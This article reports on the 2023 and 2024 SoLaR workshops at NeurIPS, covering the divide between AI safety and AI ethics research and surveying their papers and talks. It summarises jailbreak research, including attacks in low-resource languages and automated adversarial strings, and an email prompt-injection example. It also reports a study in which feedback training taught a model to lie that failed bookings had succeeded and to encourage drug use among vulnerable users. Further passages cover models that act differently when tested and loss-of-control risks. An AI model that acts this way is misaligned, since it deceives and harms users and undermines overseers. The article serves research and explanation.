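# The SoLaR 2024 workshop on socially responsible language modelling research at NeurIPS

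## The first SoLaR workshop in 2023 and the divide it set out to bridge

SoLaR 2024 was the second workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, a one-day meeting on 14 December 2024 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in Vancouver. It had five invited talks, about 70 papers and a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing language models that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), one of the organisers' aims was to get the AI safety community talking and working with the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) community.

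A language model is a system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and follow instructions. SoLaR began in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT brought such models to public attention. During 2023, the two groups of researchers that the workshop set out to bring together argued publicly about what to fear from these models.

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, ends with workshops that are smaller and less formal than the main programme. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* (Lin, Lourentzou et al., 2023) set the rules for that year. Teams of researchers submitted short proposals, and the workshop chairs chose among them. Each workshop lasted seven to nine hours on a single day, and the chairs wanted "discussion of work in progress" more than finished results. Organisers could moderate a panel at their own workshop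 but could not give a talk.

SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) capped papers at five pages and said there would be no formal proceedings, meaning no official published volume. ML for Systems (2023), a workshop held on the same day as the first SoLaR, had the same policy and noted that it leaves authors free to publish the work later in a journal or at a conference. Many workshop papers are therefore early versions, and their numbers deserve some caution.

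### Two communities, one model

The AI safety community works mainly on preventing severe harm from capable AI, including misuse and loss of human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the community's ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that an AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity. The community's technical programme owes much to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named five problems for engineers to solve. They include reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and robustness to distributional shift, which means behaving well on inputs unlike those in the training data.

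The FATE community, which much of the literature calls "AI ethics", often starts from harms that people have already observed. Its members draw on critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics as well as computer science. Roytburg and Miller write that when a model fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the society and institutions that produced the system and at the old inequalities it spreads. The two groups also differ over "alignment", which means making an AI system act as its developers, users or society intend. Safety researchers mostly treat it as a problem of control, whereas FATE researchers ask whose intentions should count.

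The two groups also publish in different places, so a person could follow one literature closely for years and rarely see the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,550 papers to compare the groups. For ethics, they used the full record of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. New safety work often appears first as a preprint or a blog post.

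Two posters from the first Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop, held at NeurIPS in 2023, show what this means in practice. Both teams studied the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

James Campbell, Phillip Guo and Richard Ren studied dishonesty by instructing the model to lie and then searching its internals for where the lying happened. Three separate methods pointed to the same five layers. The researchers got the lying model to answer honestly by intervening on 46 attention heads (small components that carry information from one word to another), less than 1% of the total. In a study of discrimination, Jacob-Junqi Tian and colleagues had the same model and three others identify stereotypes in text without worked examples. Having the model reason before it answered improved accuracy more than switching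 to a larger model did, and the written reasoning let people see how the model had reached its judgement.

The two posters don't contradict each other, and both teams wanted to understand better how the model arrives at what it writes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found similar overlap on a larger scale, with concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appearing in both literatures.

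### Why they were at odds in 2023

The bad feeling between the AI ethics and AI safety communities predated ChatGPT. Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) recounts a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently gone on leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

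In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, recounts that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the risks of AI to society. They thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and overlooked harms that the industry was already causing. The signatories of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* had written about the risks of large language models in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Their response to the letter called the harms "real and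 present" and traced them to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

In late May an essay from the Carnegie Council, *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), warned that people who should be natural allies were "increasingly at each other's throats", and that vested interests stood to gain. A one-sentence statement released six days later put the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An essay in Scientific American disagreed and named wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

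Roytburg and Miller describe the main complaint on each side. One is the distraction argument, that worrying about unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised groups. The other is that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build into a model or its training.

The distraction argument depends on there being a fixed amount of attention, so that more for one concern means less for the other. Brauner and Chan (2023) rejected choosing between them in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME magazine in August, arguing that people who take the extreme risks seriously should talk about present harms too. Chan is also listed as a SoLaR organiser. Bristow and colleagues go further, arguing that the picture of two camps is mostly wrong because views on AI vary in many ways and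 the two communities share considerable goodwill. They recommend testing the contested claims empirically where possible.

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Their tests against chance suggest that the divide is real but smaller than that figure implies. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. About half of the researchers with at least two papers had published in both fields. This classification relies on keywords and is therefore rough, but it suggests that the two camps are not completely separate.

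### The programme of 16 December 2023

The first SoLaR workshop took place in New Orleans. According to the NeurIPS programme, it aimed to foster responsible and ethical research on language models and to have researchers address risks from early in development instead of after release. The description listed "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety" together. The organisers also invited submissions from philosophy, law and policy.

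Twelve researchers organised the workshop: Usman Anwar, Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Robert Kirk, David Krueger, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis. The workshop chairs had written that they saw no clear need for more than five or six organisers, and that many proposals were too broad. SoLaR went against both pieces of advice, but it had a better reason than most workshops because it aimed to join two fields. Krueger and Bowman, for instance, came from safety research, and Blodgett from work on social bias in language technology.

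Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the divide: attacking the other side, refusing to engage with it, "compartmentalized coexistence", and critical bridging. A shared venue does not settle much by itself. If it fails, it will probably end in coexistence, where each group presents its own priorities, nobody presses the hard disagreements, and everyone leaves with an impression of unity. Bridging requires structured disagreement or a problem that both sides have defined together.

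The six invited talks lasted forty minutes each, taking up four hours of the day. NeurIPS published their titles without abstracts, so we can identify their subjects more reliably than their arguments.

| Speaker | Title of the talk |
| --- | --- |
| Diyi Yang | LLM As A Cultural Interlocutor? Rethinking Socially Aware NLP in Practice |
| Deborah Raji | Grounded Evaluations for Assessing Real-World Harms |
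| Anton Korinek | Economic Disruption and Alignment of LLMs |
| Yejin Choi | Can LLMs Keep a Secret and Serve Pluralistic Values? |
| Andy Zou | Universal Jailbreaks |
| Owain Evans | Can LLMs reason without Chain-of-Thought? |

Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Raji, known for her work on auditing AI systems, spoke in the morning on subjects close to FATE research. The last two speakers of the afternoon spoke about safety. Zou discussed jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. He was the lead author of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a paper from that summer on attacks that carry over from one model to another.

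Evans asked about chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. This matters for oversight because people can check only the reasoning that a model writes down. Evans also had a paper at the workshop, with Rudolf Laine and Alexander Meinke, on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently during the test. Only the most capable models of the time beat chance on their benchmark.

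The two talks whose titles most plainly combine topics from both sides of the divide came in between. Korinek, an economist, paired economic disruption with alignment. Choi, whose research includes teaching machines moral and common-sense judgement, paired privacy with pluralistic values, the idea that people's values differ and that a model should not reduce them to one standard.

The schedule put FATE subjects early and safety subjects late, which looks a good deal like coexistence, and speakers giving lectures did not have to answer one another. The hour-long panel was a better chance for argument. NeurIPS's *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) lists Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, as moderator. The panellists were David Bau and Roger Grosse, who study the inner workings and training of neural networks, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran,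 a Google researcher on fairness, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models. The panel's title was the same as the workshop's, with no question attached, whereas the 2024 organisers gave their panel a pointed question.

Some of the submitted papers connected the two fields more than the schedule did. Swanand Kadhe and colleagues studied unlearning, which removes unwanted material from a model without retraining it from scratch. They found that one popular method could make a model less fair, which a safety team would miss without a fairness test, and they proposed a correction.

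Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the common practice of training models on people's choices between two answers. They proved that when those people have different values, the standard method in effect combines their choices by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In a hypothetical case, six people in ten slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and the other four find A seriously harmful. Counting wins selects A, while weighing how much each person gains or loses selects B. The researchers' alternative method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, which reveals this kind of disagreement. It also improved safety by making models much less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

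Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues compared "alignment" to an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word that people rally around without agreeing on its meaning. They asked researchers to state which behaviours they mean by it and who defined them.

### The best paper

The award went to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University. The organisers chose it from 121 submissions, according to the Brown computer science department's announcement, *Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini, And Stephen Bach Earn A Socially Responsible Language* (2024). The researchers found that the safety training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, carried over poorly to languages with little training data. In their test, the safeguards failed 79% of the time in these languages, compared with less than 1% in English, according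 to the announcement. They also failed far less often in other languages with more training data.

For safety researchers, this was a case of distributional shift. Developers had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly in a few languages, and the refusals did not generalise to the rest. FATE researchers could recognise an inequality they had long described, in which companies build for English speakers first and others get a worse product. The paper linked these concerns by arguing that limited training data in some languages used to disadvantage mainly their speakers, but now put every user at risk because anyone could exploit the gap. Its proposed remedy, safety testing and safeguards across many more languages, would serve both communities without requiring either to accept the other's ranking of risks.

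The workshop continued to invite work on language models for low-resource languages in its calls for papers for 2024 and for the third edition, SoLaR (2025).

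## The call for papers and the research presented in 2024

The organisers of the second workshop wanted to draw attention to new directions in responsible language-model research and to get separate communities working together. The description on the NeurIPS site mentions safety and FATE researchers, as well as technical and policy people. The 2023 description mentioned neither pair.

### The organisers and their call

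Twelve people organised the workshop, the same number as in 2023. Six of them returned from that year: Usman Anwar, David Krueger, Alan Chan, Yawen Duan, Robert Kirk and Xin Chen. Yejin Choi, who had given one of the 2023 talks, joined as an organiser, along with Maarten Sap, Abulhair Saparov, Kayo Yin, Liwei Jiang and Valentina Pyatkin. Samuel Bowman and Su Lin Blodgett, one from each side of the divide, left. The new team still had people from each side, since Krueger stayed and Sap studies social bias and toxic language. Anwar, Chan, Choi, Krueger and Saparov had already co-authored, with many others, a long 2024 survey of open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*.

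The call for papers covered bias and exclusion, privacy, security, alignment, auditing, interpretability, the crowdworkers behind the models and uses of language models for social good. It also covered agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. The organisers cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Andy Zou's paper on universal jailbreaks as examples of the work they wanted.

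Authors chose between two tracks. The technical track was mainly for experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory. The sociotechnical track took qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual work, and had its own reviewers. The organizers' rule of thumb was that a paper suited to the AI ethics conferences FAccT or AIES would also suit this track.

Separate reviewers make sense because a legal argument should go to someone who can judge it. The drawback is that a safety engineer who reviews for the technical track may never read a legal argument.

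At least two people reviewed each paper without knowing who wrote it, and authors got their decisions less than a month after the deadline. Authors could also submit the same work to the main NeurIPS conference or to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, so several of the papers also exist in longer versions, some under new titles.

### What the workshop accepted

The programme lists 71 papers, including six spotlights, but does not show which track each was submitted to. In the table below, we have grouped the papers by theme, based mostly on their titles, and put each in only one group even where two would fit.

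| Theme | Papers | Spotlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, including alignment training, attacks, defences and tests of risky abilities | 25 | 4 |
| Governance, law and ethics | 11 | 0 |
| Differing values, cultures and languages | 9 | 0 |
| Reliability, evaluation methods and privacy | 9 | 1 |
| Uses of language models and their effects on society | 9 | 0 |
| Bias and fairness | 8 | 1 |

Safety is by far the largest group of papers. Several of them concern jailbreaks, ways to undo unlearning, or models that hide their abilities when tested. Much of the work on cultures and differing values is close to FATE research, but even with those papers added, the FATE group has only 17.

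The fairness spotlight was *On Demonstration Selection for Improving Fairness in Language Models*, by Song Wang and colleagues. The paper studies how to choose demonstrations, the worked examples a user puts in a prompt, so that the model treats people more fairly. Most of the same team also had a poster on a benchmark for measuring fairness.

### Training a model on its users' approval

Developers usually fine-tune chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a tempting alternative because they are free and come from the people the company wants to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, examines what a model learns from such ratings if some users approve of answers that harm them. The paper was a SoLaR spotlight under a slightly different title.

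The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round of training, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and an algorithm called KTO made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated model then went into the next round.

Some of the simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Others tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Another group asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the rest asked political questions that revealed their own views. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the drug use and claiming failed bookings had gone through. It also agreed with extreme political opinions, although it had leaned towards agreement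 from the start.

At this stage every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. So the researchers reran the therapy setting with only a minority of "gameable" users, whose approval the model could win by harmful means. In the most extreme version, 2% of users were gameable.

To see why so few people can matter, suppose that out of 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up for sound advice and two give it for being told to go ahead and take the drug. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. One that gives each user the answer they reward gets all 100. Training that pushes towards the highest total will favour the third chatbot's behaviour, as long as the conversation contains some clue about which kind of user is asking.

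In the experiment, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users, whose backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while giving the other 98% of users appropriate advice. This also happened when the researchers did not tell the model that the gameable users were gullible. Paid annotators are safer in this one respect, because a model usually has no information about the annotator and so cannot tailor its answer to that person.

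Standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests average over many ordinary inputs, so they are unlikely to catch behaviour that appears only with particular users.

Two obvious remedies did not work well either. Mixing in safety examples improved the model's test scores but barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

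No real people took part in the study, an obvious limitation that the researchers acknowledge. They also call the simulated feedback in one of their settings unrealistic. They argue that the result needs only a small fraction of real users to rate answers in this way, which seems a modest assumption. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

A related problem arose in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and later withdrew the update because the model had become far too flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought several changes had together caused the problem. The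 episode therefore supports the general warning about user ratings more than the specific finding about targeting.

### How firmly alignment training holds

Williams and colleagues began with a safety-trained model and undid much of that training in a few rounds. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Peking University proposed a general reason why this is so easy. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour with a far smaller set of examples. The researchers argue that the model still tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour.

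Elasticity in a language model has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it returns when someone trains it in the opposite direction. "Resist" here describes a statistical tendency and doesn't imply intention.

To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They trained the first copy on answers from the second, which moves it forward. They also trained the second copy on answers from the first, which moves it back towards pretraining. They compared the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a dataset of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 for the copy moving back and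 0.202 for the copy moving forward.

Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The gap was sometimes tiny, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. Part of the gap may also exist because the earlier copies write more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model to learn, regardless of its tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

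In the more direct rebound experiment, the researchers gave models between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, such as safe replies or positive film reviews, followed by up to 2,000 bad ones. Models given more good examples did better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse once they were given the bad ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which is worrying because developers have been increasing both.

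The theory behind this treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. Under certain assumptions about how the data are distributed, further training on a little unrelated data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data faster than its fit to the pretraining data. If the pretraining dataset is *k* times as large as the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly *k* times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull.

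The researchers say their assumption about the data needs testing and they could not afford to follow a model through its whole training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. A later version of the paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics.

Ji and colleagues argue that if alignment can be reversed with little effort, models that anyone can download would be much easier to misuse. The argument should also interest FATE researchers, because it applies to any behaviour that developers add late in training with little data, which presumably includes relying less on stereotypes.

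### Safeguards in 24 languages

The best paper of 2023 had shown that GPT-4's refusals often failed in languages with little training data. In another spotlight paper, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) asked whether newer models from several companies still had this weakness and what the European Union should do about it. They adapted the earlier team's rules for judging whether a model had complied with a request.

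They tested five leading models in all 24 official EU languages, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each. Google Translate produced the translations, and a language model sorted the answers. They estimated how much text exists in each language from its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 complied with harmful requests more often in languages with less text. The researchers found no significant relationship for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and no evidence that any of the models refused harmless requests more often in those languages.

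This is encouraging, but EU languages are a fairly easy test. By the researchers' figures, the official languages they class as low-resource have only about 2 million native speakers in the EU, compared with about 327 million for the high-resource languages other than English. Machine translation also added errors. Of 19 harmful requests that got an answer in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation.

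The policy proposal deals with a conflict between safety and usefulness. Instructing a model to "think in English" can make it safer but worse at tasks that depend on the local language, and a model that refuses every request in Maltese is safe but useless to people who need it to work in Maltese. Kanepajs and colleagues therefore want developers of the most capable models to report how well a model works in each of the 24 languages and how easily people can jailbreak it in any language. The second requirement has to be broader because an attacker can pick whichever language works.

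They wanted reporting to come before binding standards because there was no agreed benchmark for a law to refer to. Cost is a weak objection to their plan, since the whole study used less than $200 of computing. All five models date from 2024 and have successors, so the results are limited evidence about current systems, but the low cost makes the test easy to repeat.

### Watching AI systems after release

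Testing a model before release cannot show what happens once millions of people use it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should collect this information because companies have little incentive to publish it and outside researchers seldom have access to it.

The paper calls for three kinds of information: which industries are adopting which models, what people do with the resulting applications, and what harm or benefit follows. Its main argument is that this information should be connected, hence the word "interconnected" in the title. For example, a report that a hiring tool discriminated against an applicant describes a single incident. If usage data also show that many companies screen CVs with the same few systems, the applicant may be losing out at all of those companies,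 and a regulator knows which systems to examine.

They take drug regulation as one model. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' reports with data on whole populations, and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug. They also mention transport accident investigation, which has sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries.

The advice to governments starts with incident reports, then covers figures such as usage by sector and region. Voluntary requests are quicker, but they bias the data because most of it will come from the most cooperative companies. Mandatory reporting avoids that bias but usually needs legislation.

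The main difficulties are users' privacy and companies' commercial secrets. Models that people can run on their own machines are an even harder case, because no company sees how they are used.

Governments have since focused mainly on incident reporting. The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law provides for the routine figures on use by sector that Stein and colleagues wanted alongside the incident data.

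*Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024) examined who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm. It drew on British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the car is not liable for how it drives itself. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that grew out of the paper, sets out five levels of autonomy. Liability stays largely with the user at the lowest two, and shifts towards the developer as the agent makes more of its own decisions. Courts would find such levels harder to apply to an agent than to a car, because a car has an obvious driver's seat and an agent may depend on several companies' software.

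All of this assumes that human users notice when an AI system goes wrong. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations test this by secretly inserting mistakes into the advice their staff get from an AI system and seeing who catches them. Many companies already do something similar by sending employees fake scam emails.

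Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A drill alone cannot establish this, because a medical student who accepts a false diagnosis may trust the AI too much or may not know the answer. The organisation also needs to know how the student performs without help. Drills also pose risks to patients, so the researchers would let some doctors suspend them. In settings such as nuclear command, they would confine drills to training exercises. They propose experiments to test whether the drills are worthwhile but do not report a trial.

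### How far the papers cross over

*Targeted Manipulation* and *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, both spotlight papers, each examine a standard safety problem and show that the answer depends on who the user is. This combination of safety research with attention to differences among users is not typical of the programme.

The eight papers on bias and fairness share no authors with the 25 safety papers. The numbers are small and depend on how one sorts the papers, but the gap fits the wider pattern that Roytburg and Miller found. Even some papers on similar subjects had no authors in common. Kanepajs and colleagues tested safeguards across languages, while a separate team adapted a test of social stigma into Spanish and Japanese, though both were dealing with tests that work best in English.

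Governance papers had more authors in common. Merlin Stein and Jamie Bernardi worked on both the monitoring paper and the reliance drills, Richard Moulange on the drills and the multilingual study, and Connor Dunlop on monitoring and liability. Shared authors link seven of the 11 governance papers, none of which was a spotlight. The group also has ties to fairness research through Weiwei Pan and Siddharth Swaroop, who worked on *Levels of Autonomy* and had a poster on how to test models for bias.

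Work on people's differing values is the other area of overlap. Hannah Rose Kirk, one of the invited speakers, co-wrote a paper on training models to reflect diverse preferences, and other papers covered learning from people who disagree and adapting models to different cultures. Four of the organisers, Choi, Sap, Jiang and Pyatkin, co-wrote a paper on safety moderation that people can inspect and adjust. According to its title, the system offers both transparency and safety, which is close to what the call for papers requested.

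## The five invited talks of 14 December 2024

Each of the five invited speakers at the second SoLaR workshop had forty minutes. Been Kim and Zico Kolter spoke in the morning, and Rida Qadri, Peter Henderson and Hannah Rose Kirk in the afternoon. Their fields are much the same as the topics of the 2023 talks, which ranged from culture and plural values to jailbreaks.

NeurIPS's published programme lists a video of each talk but no titles or abstracts. The speakers' papers from 2023 to 2025 are a good guide to what they were working on, but don't record what they said in Vancouver.

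### Been Kim: what people can learn from a machine

Kim, a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, works on interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers often want such explanations to debug a model or catch it misbehaving. Kim also wants people to learn from the model. She writes on her website that humans and machines should communicate in "higher-level, human-friendly concepts" that make sense to everyone.

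She and her colleagues tried this in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, so it presumably learned ideas that people have missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find some of those ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lines of play it preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for patterns in the numbers that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To test which were teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept, then checked whether it played more like the strong version in new positions. They also dropped concepts they could explain as well with human games as with AlphaZero's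 own, since people probably knew those already.

Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set. All four improved, though the sample is tiny and practice alone may explain some of the gain. Chess is also an unusually easy setting for this work because AlphaZero's wins show its strength. In medicine or economics, it would be much harder to tell a superhuman idea from a mistake.

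A journal version, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Later that year, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Chess models may therefore still have plenty to teach people, but their most useful ideas could be the hardest to put in human terms.

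Language models offer another route because people can ask them questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should explain itself as a good teacher would, by keeping track of what the user knows and offering help without waiting for the user to ask the right question.

The teacher may lie, and Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives people. They say that examining a model's internals suits high-stakes safety work better. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering parts of it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence from its own internals. They report no experiment that tries this. They also wrote, in June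 2025, that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that this gave people time to catch up.

Kim aims to stop human understanding from falling behind, whereas *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes interpretable models designed for AI agents to read. The models that agents could interpret more easily also led to better results on later tasks, but future user studies would need to test whether people find them easier to understand too.

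### Zico Kolter: robustness and a seat on OpenAI's board

Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chaired its Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024, OpenAI made this an independent board committee with the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit that controls the company, and Kolter gained the right to observe the for-profit company's board meetings.

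His research concerns deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. In May 2024 he spoke at the MLSys conference on "AI Robustness and Security in the Age of LLMs". He was also a co-author of Andy Zou's 2023 paper on universal jailbreaks. The researchers used an automated search to find strings of characters that made a model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request by agreeing. They ran the search on models whose inner workings were public, but the strings often worked on commercial models too, so a company can't rely on keeping its model secret to prevent such attacks.

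In a SoLaR spotlight paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tried to do the same with images and found that attacks on one model very rarely worked on others. In a poster at the workshop, Tony Wang and colleagues tried to stop a model from helping with just one dangerous task. Popular defences failed even at that, and their own improved defence still had gaps.

People have good reason to doubt claims of progress here, since attackers have broken many defences that looked sound at first. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), recorded two months after the workshop, Kolter agreed that nobody yet knew how to fix the problem fully, but he thought models were becoming more robust.

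Kolter expects the dangers of AI to arrive in order, starting with outsiders manipulating someone else's AI system. If an assistant reads and answers a professor's email, for example, a stranger could send a message telling it to ignore its instructions and send out acceptance letters. Companies have a strong commercial reason to prevent this, because nobody will buy an agent that occasionally publishes their private accounts. The second danger is users who deliberately use capable models for harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The third is loss of control, where the AI system itself is the source of the danger. He wants work on all three now because the later dangers are far more severe.

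On misuse, Kolter said that knowledge that can do harm can also help people develop vaccines or secure software, so removing all biology from a model is neither practical nor desirable. He was least sure about loss of control. He no longer found the subject speculative, as he had a few years earlier, but he said researchers still relied on "vibes" to judge how much their work lowered the risk.

His interviewer objected that users find it tedious to approve every command an agent runs, so they will keep giving agents more freedom, and that a model that might sabotage research into its own behaviour is especially difficult to study. Kolter replied that dropping the approval step is still a long way from full autonomy, because companies do not give such agents access to their own weights, the numbers that make up the model. He also favoured looking for technical or policy measures that would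 slow a rapid take-off in capabilities. He did not expect systems that companies use only internally to become the chief concern in the near future. He made that forecast in early 2025, in a field that moves quickly, and he urged people to stay ready to change their views.

Gray Swan also sells testing tools to the big AI laboratories, which is a little awkward for someone overseeing safety at one of them. But a board with nobody who understood attacks on models would struggle to question what the company's engineers told it.

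### Rida Qadri: South Asia as an image generator shows it

Qadri, a research scientist at Google, studies people whom a model can fail even when nobody attacks it. The SoLaR call for papers had cited one of her studies as an example of work on bias and exclusion. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues asked people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh to judge how text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, depict their cultures.

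Researchers usually test such a model by deciding in advance what counts as a failure, generating many images and counting the failures. Qadri and colleagues instead held group discussions with people from the communities depicted. Participants suggested prompts that mattered to them, looked at the resulting images and explained what was wrong.

Participants said the model sometimes failed to recognise a cultural subject. It also tended to treat the region's dominant culture as the standard, so that "South Asian" images looked Indian. Other images repeated clichés of poverty or exoticism. The researchers connect these images to a long history of outsiders portraying the region, and to inequalities both within South Asia and between it and the West.

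A test that counted dark and light skin, or men and women, could miss most of this. For example, an image may show people of the right ethnicity in a street that local people would not recognise.

The study is valuable because it helped find out what to measure, which outsiders are badly placed to do. It was not meant to measure how common the failures are. A few group discussions can't show that, and nobody can repeat them for every culture each time a company updates its product. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), by Qadri and three colleagues, turns some of the study's concerns into tests that others can repeat. It examines how language models describe places around the world and which cultures appear in their travel recommendations, and separates cultures that the models left out from those they reduced to a single theme.

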